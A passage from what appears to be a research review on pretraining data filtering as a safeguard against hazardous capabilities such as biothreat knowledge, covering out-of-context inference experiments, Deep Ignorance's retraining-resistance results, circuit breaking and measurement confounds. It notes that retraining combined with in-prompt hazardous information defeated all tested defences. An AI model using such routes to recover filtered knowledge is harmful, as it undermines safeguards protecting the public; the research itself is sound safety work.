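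The model correctly named the city behind a code name 56% of the time on average. It could also often choose a local food from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries. It did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances in its prompt. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, so the fine-tuned model had probably identified the city during training.

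In another task, the model had to learn from examples of single flips how often a coin landed heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models rarely stated the right figure, but the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on from the probability they gave to "0.8".

Filtering out the name "Paris" would not have prevented the first result. A developer would also have to remove enough of the distances, which a model needs for ordinary geography. The deductive closure of family facts poses the same difficulty, except that here the model does the deduction itself and can use noisy clues.

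The experiment is easier in one respect than recovering medical knowledge filtered out of the training data, because GPT-3.5 had already been trained on text about Paris and only had to identify the city. A model trained without any text about Paris might locate the city on a map but could not name it or describe its food. A model reconstructing a missing laboratory protocol would have to work out steps that were not in its training data. Treutlein and colleagues think models of that time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety, and the models they tested often failed on more complicated tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, but the two models may differ in more than size.

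Later work has found broader inferences. As *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to behave in general as if it were living in the 19th century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to make risky choices and could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns models that use facts from earlier training to make sense of later examples. A filter for a forbidden subject would probably let a list of old bird names through. But most of these results come from fine-tuning on text chosen to contain one pattern, and the clues may be harder to combine when scattered through ordinary pretraining data.

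### Missing knowledge and the ability to use it

Someone can also give a filtered model the missing facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did poorly on the WMDP biology questions and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text over 10,000 steps, far longer than the two or three steps in Glarou and Jaggi's test. Much of the difference may come from what was measured, since *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of the subject and Glarou and Jaggi tested prediction of medical papers.

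When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, however, the filtered models could read the technical passage and answer questions about it. Removing that ability as well as the facts would presumably damage reading or reasoning in general, which developers want to keep. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be able to do much of what an unfiltered one can.

O'Brien and colleagues found that "circuit breaking", which disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text, complements filtering by making information supplied in the prompt harder to use. None of their defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. For much the same reason as Lee, Rathi and Radford expect filtering to help with monitoring even if models become good at learning from a prompt.

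### What else changes when text is removed

Filtering changes more than a model's knowledge of the target. Glarou and Jaggi trained their filtered and unfiltered models for the same number of steps, so the filtered model was trained on other text in place of the missing 20%, or about 25% more permitted text than the unfiltered model. This probably explains why its general error was slightly lower. The extra text may also hide a loss in performance caused by removing medicine. Rathi and Radford's token filters can have the opposite effect, because marked tokens take up space in the training text but the model learns nothing from them.

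O'Brien and colleagues matched the number of training tokens by training the filtered models on some text twice. In one version, they also replaced text removed from the last phase of training with scientific documents that had passed a second check, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. A further step would be a control intervention that filters out an equal amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as law, and replaces it in the same way.

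The filters also remove text that developers want to keep. Glarou and Jaggi set their document filter to catch 99% of medical documents, and as a result only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. A threshold that balanced the two kinds of error would have left 15% of the medical documents in. Their token filter hid 20% of all tokens in the billion-parameter model, although its balanced threshold would have hidden only 9.2%. Some of the loss in biology is therefore excess loss from discarding biology text. The +0.44 for document filtering is better read as a rough upper limit on the loss from leaving out that much medicine than as an estimate of the necessary loss.

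More accurate labels would bring the measured loss closer to the unavoidable loss. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Filtering more text made up for poor labels, especially in larger models, but hurt performance in every subject.

None of these experiments shows how much capability a frontier model would lose from filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, document filtering raised error in biology by 0.49, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.44 as the models grew from 113 million to about a billion parameters, with no clear trend. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit could reverse at larger scale, because a more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They also relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and the developer of a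 frontier model may have no stronger model to do the labelling.
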